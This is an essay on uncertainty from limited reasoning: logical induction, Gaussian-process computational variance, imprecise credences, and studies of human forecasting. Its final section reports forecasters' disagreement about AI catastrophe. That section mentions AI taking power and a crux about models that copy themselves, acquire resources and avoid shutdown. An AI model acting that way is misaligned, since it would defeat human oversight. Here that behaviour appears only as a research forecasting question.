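- **Every price settles down.** If a price kept moving between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high each time, and its profits would have no limit.
- **The final prices are coherent.** Every provable sentence ends at 1, every disprovable one at 0, and the rest obey the laws of probability.
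- **The reasoner learns patterns before she sees the proofs.** If a fast program can generate an endless series of theorems, she eventually gives each new one a price near 1 by the time it appears, however long its proof. Garrabrant and colleagues compare her to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.
- **Where no fast program can find a pattern, she uses frequencies.** If far-off digits of pi really are hard to predict, she will come to give a probability of about 10% to each one being a 7.

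The last result comes closest to justifying a starting probability of 50% that a digit is odd. But it concerns the long run over an endless series of questions, so it gives almost no guidance on one question after an hour's thought. Someone could replace the first million days of prices with random numbers and the sequence would still meet the criterion, because any trader's gains from those days are finite.

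No program can calculate, for every theorem, how long its probability will take to come within a chosen distance of 1. Anyone who had such a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable, and logicians have shown that no program can do that for a theory rich enough to describe computations.

The algorithm also has no way of choosing what to think about, and is far too slow to use. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that the way it updates its beliefs is not very transparent. So it offers little guidance on how far a credence should move after a particular step of an argument. It is still useful as a standard for someone with an hour to think. She does not have to know every consequence of her beliefs, but she should correct any error that a quick check would reveal.

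### Uncertainty from limited data and from limited computation

In one area of statistics, researchers can say exactly how much uncertainty an unfinished calculation adds. A Gaussian process is a method for estimating an unknown curve or surface from noisy measurements, such as the temperature across a county from readings at weather stations. It assumes that temperatures at nearby places tend to be similar, so a reading in one village reduces the uncertainty about the next. With n readings, the exact calculation takes work proportional to n³. Doubling the readings therefore multiplies the work by eight, so people with very large data sets often use approximations.

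Jonathan Wenger and colleagues, in *Posterior and Computational Uncertainty in Gaussian Processes* (2022), showed how to include the unfinished part of the calculation in the stated uncertainty. Their method works in steps. After i steps, the variance of the estimate at any one place is

total variance = [v − c K⁻¹ cᵀ] + [c (K⁻¹ − Cᵢ) cᵀ]

Here v is the variance at that place before any readings, and c lists the covariances between that place and each reading. K is the table of covariances among the readings, including their noise. Most of the computation goes into finding its inverse, K⁻¹, and Cᵢ is the approximation to that inverse after i steps. The first bracket is the uncertainty from limited data, and the second is the uncertainty from limited computation. The second never grows from one step to the next and reaches zero after at most n steps.

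The simplest case has one unknown number. Sam wants to know a cellar's temperature, and his initial uncertainty has a variance of 1. He has written down readings from four thermometers, each with a noise variance of 1, and he works through them one at a time.

| Readings processed | Total variance | From limited data | From limited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
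| 2 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

At the start, four-fifths of Sam's uncertainty is reflection-resolvable. By the end none is, and only another thermometer would reduce what remains. The method can make this split because it treats readings he has not processed as if he had not seen them, just as the careful multiplier treated the digits she had rounded away. The last column also equals the variance of the remaining change in his estimate. After processing one reading, for example, he should expect finishing the calculation to move his estimate about half a degree up or down.

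The order of the work matters too. If Sam had first added the four readings and then processed the total as a single observation, one step would have removed all the computational uncertainty. This shortcut is obvious with four readings, but usually not with 100,000 from different places.

Both brackets in the formula contain K⁻¹, the quantity that takes so long to compute. It cancels when one adds them, so an analyst who stops early can calculate her total uncertainty exactly but generally cannot tell how much of it comes from each source. She also has to assume that her covariances and noise level are right. If she is wrong about how quickly temperature varies with distance, neither bracket includes that error. The formula also applies to only one kind of calculation with one kind of model, and nobody has a similar formula for how much a jury's verdict might change with another day's deliberation.

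### Reflection that is not calculation

People often change their minds by thinking about what their evidence supports, even when they have no calculation left to finish. Suppose a historian is 50% confident that a fire destroyed a town's church in the twelfth century. She then reads three chronicles that report the fire. She judges each report to be twice as likely if the fire happened as if it didn't, so the odds become 8 to 1, a credence of 89%. Later she rereads the same chronicles, notices that two of them use the same odd phrase, and realises that one writer copied the other. She now has only two independent reports, so the odds fall to 4 to 1 and her credence to 80%.

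She may also wonder whether "twice as likely" was right. Perhaps chroniclers invented fires more often than she assumed, and a report is only 1.5 times as likely if the fire happened as if it didn't. Two such reports would take her to 69%. If a report is three times as likely, two would take her to 90%. A range of 69 to 90% could express how far she might move by thinking harder about the same chronicles. A standard Bayesian would not have this doubt, because the theory assumes that people know their own conditional probabilities exactly.

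Doubts about one's own reasoning can come from new evidence rather than from more thought. If the historian learns that she made several errors in other work that day, she has evidence about her own reliability but not about the church. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. It gives her a reason to check her work, but it may not show whether 80% is too high or too low.

### Thinking of a new explanation

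A person's probabilities can also change when she thinks of a new hypothesis. Astronomers knew for decades that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the shift, they counted it as strong evidence for his theory, although they had observed nothing new. Garrabrant and colleagues explain why this is awkward for standard Bayesianism. A perfect Bayesian has every hypothesis in mind from the beginning and has already weighed them all against past evidence, so old evidence can never make a new theory more probable.

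The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that scientists in such a case learn a logical fact, that the theory implies the old observation. This explains why credence in a theory can rise when someone completes the derivation, but not how much credence to give a theory that someone has just thought of.

A doctor whose patient has a rash gives infection a probability of 70%, allergy 20%, and "something I haven't thought of" 10%. Then she realizes that the tablets already listed in his notes could have caused the rash. Economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If the doctor gives the tablets 32% and leaves 5% for anything else, this rule divides the remaining 63% between infection and allergy in the old ratio of 7 to 2, which gives 49% and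 14%.

The rule does not determine where the 32% should come from, so the doctor has to decide by thinking about the case. The ratio should not always stay the same. If she had suspected allergy only because the rash appeared suddenly, and the tablets explain that equally well, she should take more of the 32% from allergy than from infection.

### Credences held midway through reasoning

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that some of the probabilities people hold while thinking are steps toward an answer. In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes* (2019), she distinguishes transitional attitudes, which a person forms on the way to a conclusion, from terminal attitudes, which are conclusions. On her account, credences and suspended judgments can be either, but beliefs can only be terminal.

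The historian's credence rose from 50% to 67% after the first chronicle, then to 80% and 89%, and fell back to 80% when she noticed the copying. If a colleague had asked for her view after the first chronicle, she would probably have said she wasn't finished. She could use the 67% to continue her reasoning, but it wasn't ready to go in a book.

Staffel also applies the distinction to higher-order evidence. In Staffel's view, someone who learns that her reasoning may be faulty should treat her conclusion as a transitional attitude again until she has reconsidered the question. This seems right for the historian who learns about her other errors, since nothing she has learned supports a particular new number. But deadlines can force people to act before they have finished thinking. If the book goes to press tonight, the historian needs to give her best current number, even if she intends to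 revise it.

### Should thought obey the martingale property?

A coherent person's credence equals the average of the credences she expects to hold later. This martingale property is as appealing for calculation as it is for evidence. If Nadia, who gave 50% to her digit being even, expected an evening's arithmetic to leave her at 60% on average, she would already have a reason to say 60%. A single calculation can still move a probability a lot. The careful multiplier's squared movements add up to nearly three times her initial uncertainty, but over many such problems the average total should match it.

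Garrabrant and colleagues prove a version of the property for their reasoner. Over a long series of questions, the gap between the probability it gives each sentence now and the probability it expects to give that sentence later approaches zero. The gap may be large early on, because the reasoner also has to learn how its own probabilities will change.

A strict requirement would be unfair to people for a similar reason. To predict how an hour's analysis would change her estimate of a chess position, a player might have to do most of the analysis. She can't be blamed for missing an average she could find only by finishing the analysis. But she should correct a drift she could notice with little effort. If an accountant finds that her first estimate of a firm's chance of failing usually rises by five points after she works through the books, she should add five points the next time she makes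 a first estimate.

The martingale property should not apply to every number a person holds while thinking. If the historian already knows that all three chronicles report the fire, she can predict, after working through only the first, that her 67% will rise. This is not irrational, because the 67% is a subtotal that leaves out the other two chronicles. If she had to bet at that moment, she should bet on her best guess of her final probability, and the martingale property applies to that guess.

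It can also constrain someone who knows that she may not have thought of everything. Suppose the doctor hasn't yet thought of the tablets, but sees a 20% chance that an hour's reflection will turn up a rival explanation as strong as they are, which would lower her probability of infection from 70% to 49%. If she searches and finds nothing, that probability should rise to about 75%. If she reserves only 10% for everything she hasn't thought of, she also can't think such a discovery more than 27% likely, because it would raise that 10% to 37%, and 27% of 37% is about 10%. A doctor who often thinks of strong new explanations should reserve more for those she hasn't thought of.

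When a person is unsure what her evidence supports, the property gives her a number only if she can say how likely she is to settle on each probability. If the historian thinks she is equally likely to settle on 69% or 90%, she should be at about 80% now. If she has no idea which is more likely, and further thought doesn't help, she can't calculate an average.

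## When the evidence supports no single number

The historian who couldn't choose between 69% and 90% might have a definite opinion that she can't yet put into figures, or her evidence might permit any of several figures. The philosopher Levi complained in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) that Bayesians often confuse the two. They are easy to confuse because people describe both with a range.

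Levi calls the first the "black box" reading. Each number in the range is a guess about a single credence, which the person either has without knowing it or is committed to having. The name comes from I. J. Good, who imagined precise probabilities inside a box that their owner cannot open, so she sees only the judgments that come out, such as "rain is more likely than snow". Good may not have believed in the hidden numbers, because the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* points out that he also treated precise estimates as a convenient simplification.

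The second reading is "permissibility". The person may use any probability in the range to work out what her actions are worth, and no hidden number is the correct one. This state is called indeterminate credence, and she can be in it even if she understands her own opinion perfectly, because she may judge that a single number would be arbitrary. Levi thinks even superhuman reasoners should sometimes be in this state, so finishing every calculation would not always end it.

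A person can be in both conditions at once. Suppose Ingrid's permissible probabilities for crabs feeling pain run from 20 to 70%, but she says "10 to 90%" because she has never examined her opinion closely. An hour of questioning herself could narrow her range to 20 to 70%, but more thought would not narrow it further.

Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* summarises a similar distinction, which the statistician Peter Walley drew using prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if crabs feel pain. Someone with a credence of 45% would buy it for anything under 45 cents and sell it for anything over. Ingrid might buy it for up to 20 cents, sell it for 70 cents or more, and do neither in between. Walley's theory allows two explanations for the gap. One is incompleteness, where she has trouble working out her prices because she lacks insight into her own opinions, a method of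 assessment or enough computing power. The other is indeterminacy, where she has too little information, or conflicting information, and so has no preference between buying and selling.

More self-examination or calculation can narrow a range that comes from incompleteness, but not one that comes from indeterminacy, though new evidence may narrow the latter. Suppose a port manager gives a strike a 60% chance and a storm a 70% chance, and knows nothing about whether the two are connected. The probability of both could then be anything from 30%, if they overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if every strike comes with a storm. She could multiply to get 42%, but that assumes the two are independent, and she has no grounds for assuming so. More thought won't give her any, but records of past strikes and storms might.

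The two are harder to tell apart when the difficulty is one of judgment. Ingrid cannot rank her two tests for pain, and she doesn't know whether no argument would rank them or she just hasn't thought of one that would. The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that evidence always supports a precise credence, and that people may fail to reach it because of their limited ability to process evidence. If she is right, every range is a case of incompleteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) replies that her argument shows only that some ranges come from the complexity of the evidence.

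### Ellsberg's urn

The two readings allow different choices. Levi shows this with an urn that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a player has to choose between bets that each pay $100.

| The bet pays if the ball is | Chance of winning | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | $33 |
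| Black | 0 to 2/3 | $0 to $67 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | $33 to $100 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | $67 |

The player first chooses between "red" and "black". Then, in a separate problem, she chooses between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow". Many people choose "red" and then "black or yellow", the two bets with known chances.

If the player has one credence in black, even one she can't identify, she should not strictly prefer both of those bets. If she prefers "red" to "black", her credence in black is below one third. Her credence in yellow is then above one third, so she should prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". If her credence in black is above one third, she should make the opposite choice both times.

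She has more freedom if every probability of black from 0 to 2/3 is permissible, because Levi's rule lets her choose any option that is best under at least one of them. "Red" is best if she uses 10% for black, and "black" is best if she uses 50%. In the second problem, each option is again best under one of these two probabilities, and she need not use the same one in both problems.

| Pair of choices | One hidden credence | Several permissible probabilities |
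|---|---|---|
| Red, then red or yellow | Allowed if black is at most 1/3 | Allowed |
| Black, then black or yellow | Allowed if black is at least 1/3 | Allowed |
| Red, then black or yellow | Allowed only as a tie, if black is exactly 1/3 | Allowed |
| Black, then red or yellow | Allowed only as a tie, if black is exactly 1/3 | Allowed |

When the probabilities don't settle the choice, she can use another standard. If she compares the lowest expected payment of each bet, she will choose "red" ($33 against $0) and then "black or yellow" ($67 against $33), as many people do. If someone offers her both problems together, settled by the same draw, "red" with "black or yellow" pays exactly $100 whatever the colour, and so does "black" with "red or yellow". A cautious player then has two safe pairs, though Levi's rule still allows all four.

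Evidence can settle her choice without giving her a single number. Suppose a helper looks through part of the urn and finds 20 yellow balls. At most 40 can be black, so the range for black shrinks from 0–67% to 0–44%, and every pair of choices is still allowed. If the helper finds 31 yellow balls, the range becomes 0–32%, and every permissible probability favours "red" in the first problem and "red or yellow" in the second.

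The popular choices don't prove that people have indeterminate credences. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein suggest that players apply habits from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet may be able to manipulate the odds. Some experiments have also found the pattern less often than earlier ones did.

Raising the payment for "black" to $101 gives a more direct test. A player whose credence in black was exactly one third was indifferent before and must now choose "black". A player with indeterminate credence may still choose either bet, because the expected payment for "black" runs from $0 to just over $67, a range that includes the other bet's expected payment of about $33. Her earlier indecision therefore didn't mean that she judged the two bets equally good.

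Like a small bonus, a small piece of evidence can leave someone undecided. A defender of indeterminate credences, writing on LessWrong, imagines someone whose range for "pausing AI development would reduce the risk of catastrophe" is 45 to 65%. She learns that an open letter calling for a pause has gained several thousand signatures. This might raise every probability in her range by one percentage point, making the range 46 to 66%. Someone who had been at exactly 50% would now lean towards yes, but her range still includes probabilities on both sides of 50%. Delaying a decision to wait for news this minor would have gained her nothing.

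### When learning something widens the range

The width of a probability range doesn't reliably show how much evidence there is, although Walley tentatively suggested measuring the amount of evidence this way. A range can be wide because there is little evidence, but also because the evidence conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses say that a coin is biased in opposite directions. Sometimes learning something even makes a range wider, which philosophers call dilation.

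This example is a version of a case the philosopher Roger White described in 2010. Omar knows whether his village had a railway station in 1900. Ingrid knows nothing about the village, and her permissible probabilities for a station run from 10 to 90%. Omar takes a fair coin and writes the true statement, "station" or "no station", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He paints over the original markings so that Ingrid can't tell which side is heads. Then he tosses the coin. Before she looks, her credence in heads is exactly 50%.

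The coin lands with "station" showing. The true statement is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads if the village had a station and tails if it didn't. Ingrid's probability of heads must now equal her probability that the village had a station, which ranges from 10 to 90%. If "no station" had come up, heads would have meant that there was no station, and the range would have been the same.

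| Probability of a station | Heads, before looking | Heads, if "station" shows | Heads, if "no station" shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

White thinks this is absurd. Ingrid knows nothing about the station, so seeing the word on the coin doesn't seem to give her any evidence about how it landed. She also knows in advance that her range for heads will be 10 to 90% whatever she sees. He argues that she should therefore have that range already, by the reasoning behind the martingale property.

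Defenders of indeterminate credence reply that the word is relevant. It does not change the probability of heads only for someone who gives the claim about the station a probability of exactly 50%, and Ingrid has no reason to favour that figure. They also compare her to a committee whose members hold different views about the station. The members all put heads at 50% before the toss and disagree widely after it, though none of them has reasoned badly.

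Each row of the table also obeys the martingale property, because its two later figures are equally likely and average 50%. Only the range as a whole appears to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Ingrid's two possible later states differ, even though their ranges for heads match. The permissible probability that puts heads at 90% after one word puts it at 10% after the other.

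Topey disputes this reply in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*. He argues that Joyce's standard account of indeterminate credence can lead to inconsistent beliefs when combined with the principle that people's credences should match those they expect to have. On his view, defenders of the account must either give a compelling reason to reject that principle or accept that Ingrid's credence in this case should be precise.

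Dilation also makes some decisions harder. Suppose Ingrid can bet on heads, winning $12 if she is right and losing $10 if she is wrong. Before she looks, the bet's expected value is $1. Afterwards it ranges from a loss of $7.80 to a gain of $9.80, and she no longer has a clear reason to bet. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes decisions worse on average for someone with a single credence, but Ingrid might reasonably prefer not to look. Philosophers have tried to preserve part of Good's result for people like her. A wider range does not necessarily mean that someone has made a mistake or lost evidence.

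### When no amount of evidence narrows the range

A range can also stay the same as evidence accumulates, a problem known as belief inertia. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, discusses someone who has no evidence about a coin's bias, so she allows every probability of heads between 0 and 100%. She then sees 500 heads in 1,000 tosses. Her range should shrink to a narrow band around 50%, but it remains 0 to 100%.

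An extension of Laplace's rule explains why. Tom started out as if he had already seen one red ball and one blue one. Other starting opinions are equivalent to other imagined records, and the credence in heads on the next toss is

(heads seen + heads imagined) / (tosses seen + tosses imagined)

Someone who starts as if she had seen 99,000 heads in 100,000 tosses is at 99%. After the 1,000 real tosses, she is still at 98.5%. Given enough tosses, any opinion of this kind would get close to 50%. But if the person allows every starting opinion, then however many tosses she sees, some opinions will have changed so little that her permissible probabilities still range from near 0 to near 100%.

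Joyce accepts this result. He argues that someone who really knows nothing about the coin also knows nothing about how the tosses should change her opinion. He mentions that people who find this hard to believe could exclude extreme starting points, for example by requiring every permissible credence to start between about 10 and 90% and forbidding opinions that rule out any interval of biases.

Vallinder proves that this doesn't work. Whatever the tosses show, the range will still contain everything between 10 and 90%, because for each number in it, some starting opinion within the limits changes so little in response to the tosses that it ends up there. For example, someone who starts as if she had seen 3,100 heads in 3,500 tosses begins at 89%, and after 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses she is at 80%.

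Limiting stubbornness does let more tosses narrow the range. The last column of this table shows the range when any imagined record of up to ten tosses is allowed and half of the real tosses land heads.

| Real tosses seen | Every starting opinion allowed | Imagined records of at most ten tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 10 | 0–100% | 25–75% |
| 100 | 0–100% | 45–55% |
| 1,000 | 0–100% | 49.5–50.5% |

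Two people can therefore both say "0 to 100%" before the first toss, even though only one of them will learn from the coin. Walley's response to belief inertia was similar. He considered complete ignorance trivial and of little practical use, and recommended starting with opinions that are almost completely noncommittal but still allow learning.

But the person has no evidence about the coin that favours a limit of ten over one of twenty. Vallinder argues that each such restriction goes beyond the evidence, which is what people like Joyce adopted ranges to avoid. He also argues that the problem extends far beyond coins. Someone who began with no limits on her credence in any uncertain claim could not use physics to narrow her range for the coin, because she would first have to narrow her range for the physics. He presents this as an objection to the rule that a person must allow every credence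 compatible with her evidence, and he accepts that other versions of indeterminate credence can avoid it.

A listener can question someone who gives a very wide range by asking how evidence would change it. If the speaker says she knows nothing at all about a coin's chance of heads, but would move close to 50% after seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, she already has some opinion about how evidence bears on the question.

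### Elga's two bets

Elga begins with an example where no single number seems right. A stranger in the street pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Many people would refuse to put a number on how confident you should be that the next object will also be toothpaste. Elga objects that someone who has no such number could turn down free money.

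Suppose you say "10 to 90%", and the stranger offers you two bets, one after the other. You know in advance that you will be offered both, and you will learn nothing about the bag in between. On the first bet, you lose $10 if the next object is toothpaste and win $15 if it isn't. On the second, you win $15 if it is toothpaste and lose $10 if it isn't. If you take both, you make $5 either way.

If your credence in toothpaste is a single number p, the first bet is worth 15 − 25p dollars and the second 25p − 10. The first is worth taking if p is below 60% and the second if p is above 40%, so you will always take at least one. With a range of 10 to 90%, the value of each bet runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $12.50. A permissive rule such as Levi's lets you refuse the first bet and then the second. If you do, you miss the certain $5 you would have gained by taking both. Elga calls the argument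 a variant of the Dutch book, although it involves missing a sure gain instead of suffering a sure loss.

Elga originally claimed that no plausible rule for using ranges forbids refusing both bets. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* points out a kind of rule that does, as Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich did separately, and Elga has acknowledged this. A simple rule that avoids the problem is to value each bet at the midpoint of its range. Each bet is then worth $2.50, so you would take both. But someone with indeterminate credence has no justification for choosing the midpoint.

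In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) defend permissive rules. They argue that Elga demands too much of rational choice, and that people with indeterminate credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. One way is to choose a plan for both bets before answering the first.

| Plan | Value if toothpaste is 10% likely | Value if toothpaste is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
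| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |
| Take only the first | $12.50 | −$7.50 |
| Take only the second | −$7.50 | $12.50 |
| Take both | $5 | $5 |

Taking both is $5 better than refusing both under every probability, so even a permissive rule excludes refusing both. The other three plans remain open.

The difficulty arises if you plan to take only the second bet but hesitate after refusing the first. By then, you can no longer get the certain $5. The second bet is worth somewhere between a loss of $7.50 and a gain of $12.50, and a permissive rule based only on the remaining options lets you refuse it. You avoid Elga's problem only if you treat your earlier plan as binding. Some philosophers think people should stick to their plans in this way, while others think only the options still available should matter.

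Bradley and Steele also question the step from choices to beliefs. If the argument worked, a similar one would show that nobody may find two goods, such as careers in music and medicine, impossible to compare. Someone undecided between them can also make a series of individually reasonable choices that leaves her worse off than she needed to be. Most people would conclude that she should plan carefully, not that she must have an exact exchange rate between music and medicine. The same advice is reasonable for someone who has no single probability for toothpaste.

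### Whether the ends of the range are arbitrary

Another objection is that a range replaces one suspiciously exact number with two. If nobody can justify 50% for toothpaste, it is hard to see how anyone could justify 10% and 90% over 12% and 88%.

Defenders of indeterminate credences on LessWrong accept that the ends of a range are vague, just as nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap, even though some collections clearly are heaps and others clearly aren't. On this view, "10 to 90%" roughly describes an opinion with blurred edges. Writing down the range requires some arbitrary choices, but choosing a single number requires another, because the person has to weigh considerations against each other with no reason for the weights. One reader objected that deciding which hunches are too weak to count is also arbitrary. The reply was that there is no exact standard, but that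 this doesn't make every choice equally arbitrary.

Vagueness about the ends of a range matters in some decisions. If an action is worthwhile only when the probability is at least 40%, someone whose range is "roughly 10 to 90%" knows that some of her permissible probabilities fall below that threshold and others don't. If the threshold is 11%, she can't tell whether any fall below it, and she shouldn't let the decision depend on the exact figure she wrote for the lower end.

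Treating all possibilities as equally likely, as people who prefer a single number sometimes suggest, may not produce one answer. In an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres, and someone who knows nothing else asks how likely the next cube is to have a side of 1 centimetre or less. The answer is 50% if she treats all lengths as equally likely, 25% if she treats all face areas that way, and 12.5% if she uses volumes. The methods seem equally even-handed, so she needs a further reason to prefer one.

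Ingrid could average the three answers, which gives 29%. Similarly, some defenders of precise credences would tell her to treat her difficulty as uncertainty about which test for pain is right, give each test a probability, and combine the results. This works if she has reasons for those probabilities, but otherwise she has the same problem choosing them.

The strongest practical argument for a single number comes from forecasting. Skilled forecasters give precise probabilities for messy political questions and do much better than chance, so even a reluctant best guess can contain information. Defenders of ranges on LessWrong reply that someone with a range is not guessing at random within it, and that success on questions about the next few years may not carry over to unfamiliar or distant ones. That seems right for Ingrid's question about crabs, where nobody can check her answers. But if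 a forecaster's hundreds of reluctant guesses on similar questions have proved well calibrated, she has evidence for using her next guess as her credence.

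## What thinking and discussion do to human forecasts

Someone who believes more thought would change her estimate can test this by thinking again. Psychologists have run this test on questions with known answers, so they could also see whether second estimates brought people closer to the truth.

### Asking the same person twice

If a woman guesses that a 100-metre bridge is 110 metres long, and then guesses 120, her two guesses average 115, which is worse than her first. If her second guess is 80 instead, the average is 95, which halves her error even though 80 is further off than 110. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) gives the general rule. When both guesses fall on the same side of the truth, averaging beats the first guess only if the second is closer. When they fall on opposite sides, averaging helps as long as the second is less than three times as far off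 as the first.

A second guess is most useful when it errs in a different direction from the first. People who simply answer again tend to draw on the same knowledge and repeat the same mistake. Vul and Pashler (2008), cited by Herzog and Hertwig (2014), found that averaging the two answers helped more when people waited longer before giving the second. Herzog and Hertwig suggest that the delay works because people partly forget their first answer and the facts they used to reach it.

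In their 2009 experiment, Herzog and Hertwig tried to get a different second guess without the wait. They had 101 students in Basel estimate the dates of 40 events from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, such as the discovery of electricity. Half the students then looked at their answers again. They had to assume each answer was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and give another date. The other half dated the events again without seeing their first answers.

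| What a student averages with her first estimate | Fall in error | How often the true date lies between the two |
|---|---|---|
| Her own plain second estimate | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| Her own estimate after looking for reasons she was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's first estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

The first estimates were typically off by about 130 years, so a 4% gain reduces the error by around five years. Of the 50 students who looked for reasons they were wrong, averaging made 36 more accurate and 12 less accurate. Herzog and Hertwig saw similar gains when people forecast the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election twice, once from their own point of view and once from that of someone unlike them.

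The last column shows that a person's first and second guesses make a poor range. The range between a student's two dates would have contained the true date less than one time in seven, even after she had tried to prove herself wrong. The two dates usually shared most of their error, so the distance between them didn't show how far off they were.

*Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, a critique of the experiment, disputes that the special instructions helped. Herzog and Hertwig scored each student by her median improvement over the 40 dates. A student who gives the same answer twice for more than half of the dates has a median improvement of zero, even if her other answers improve, so this score favours instructions that make people change more answers. According to the critique, the difference between the groups disappears under measures that don't depend on how many answers people repeat.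 People may have some idea of when they can't improve on their first answer, and keep it unless told to change it.

Herzog and Hertwig had ruled out one rival explanation, that the two groups competed for prizes under different rules. When 50 more students repeated their estimates under the same rule as the group that looked for mistakes, they gained only 0.7%. But the group that looked for mistakes was still the only one that could see its earlier answers. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) cite seven studies besides their own, the earliest from 1932, as evidence that averaging one person's estimates makes them more accurate. That claim looks secure, but the value of arguing with oneself is less certain.

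### Bias, noise and missing information

Second guesses help so little because the variation between a person's guesses is only part of her error. Suppose a surveyor values houses from written files. Her figures are £10,000 too high on average, which is her bias. If she valued the same house from the same file on different days, her figures would vary with a standard deviation of £20,000, which is her noise. The files also leave out facts that affect the price, such as damp in the walls, so even a perfect reader of the files would be wrong by about £30,000.

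If the three parts are independent, their squares add up, and her typical error is about £37,400. Averaging two separate valuations of each house halves the squared noise, which cuts her error by 7%, to £34,600. Removing all the noise would bring it down to £31,600, and correcting her bias as well would bring it to £30,000. To do better, she would have to visit the houses.

The statistician Ville Satopää and colleagues built a model that separates the same three parts in probability forecasts. A forecaster is biased if her probabilities are too high or too low on average. Her forecasts contain information to the extent that they are higher for events that later happen, and noise to the extent that they vary for reasons unrelated to what happens. The group applied the model to tournaments in which volunteers forecast world events, and found that training people in probabilistic reasoning and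 putting them in teams each improved accuracy, partly by reducing noise.

Training in how to reason gives a forecaster no new information about the events she is forecasting. If it makes her forecasts less noisy, then more thought could have removed some of the earlier noise. Any improvement from working in a team is harder to attribute to thought alone, because teammates share facts as well as arguments.

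### Two groups that disagreed about AI

Nobody can yet check a forecast of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, but researchers can test whether people who discuss the question at length come to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants included AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists who have shown unusual skill at forecasting. The organisers gave them incentives to share persuasive arguments, but neither group persuaded the other much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

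Some readers thought the participants hadn't spent enough time on AI, which was one topic among many. A smaller project in April and May 2023 therefore covered only AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

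The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

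The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Lowest and highest at the start | 0.0000001% and 3% | 4% and 65% |
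| Lowest and highest at the end | 0.0001% and 2% | 2.4% and 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, and the higher median was still about 167 times the lower. Not all of the narrowing was due to discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited the policy response, which was new evidence. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth now expected AI to take power without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it. The sixth gave no reason.

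The strict definition also accounts for part of the disagreement. The participants were closer on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, with medians of 1% and 32%. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary largely agreed with the concerned group, but thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general. Someone who heard only that reader's estimate for extinction could mistake the reader for a moderate sceptic.

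### The questions meant to settle the dispute

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an ideal crux between a hypothetical sceptic, who puts that chance at 1%, and a worried person, who puts it at 40%. Both think catastrophe is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. They disagree only about the chance of such growth, which the sceptic puts at 1% and the worried person at 44%. By 2030 they would know whether it had happened and would agree almost completely.

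The organisers and participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes. The participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the chance of a yes answer and the chance of catastrophe given that answer.

One question stood out for bringing opposing pairs together. The participants had to say whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

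| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
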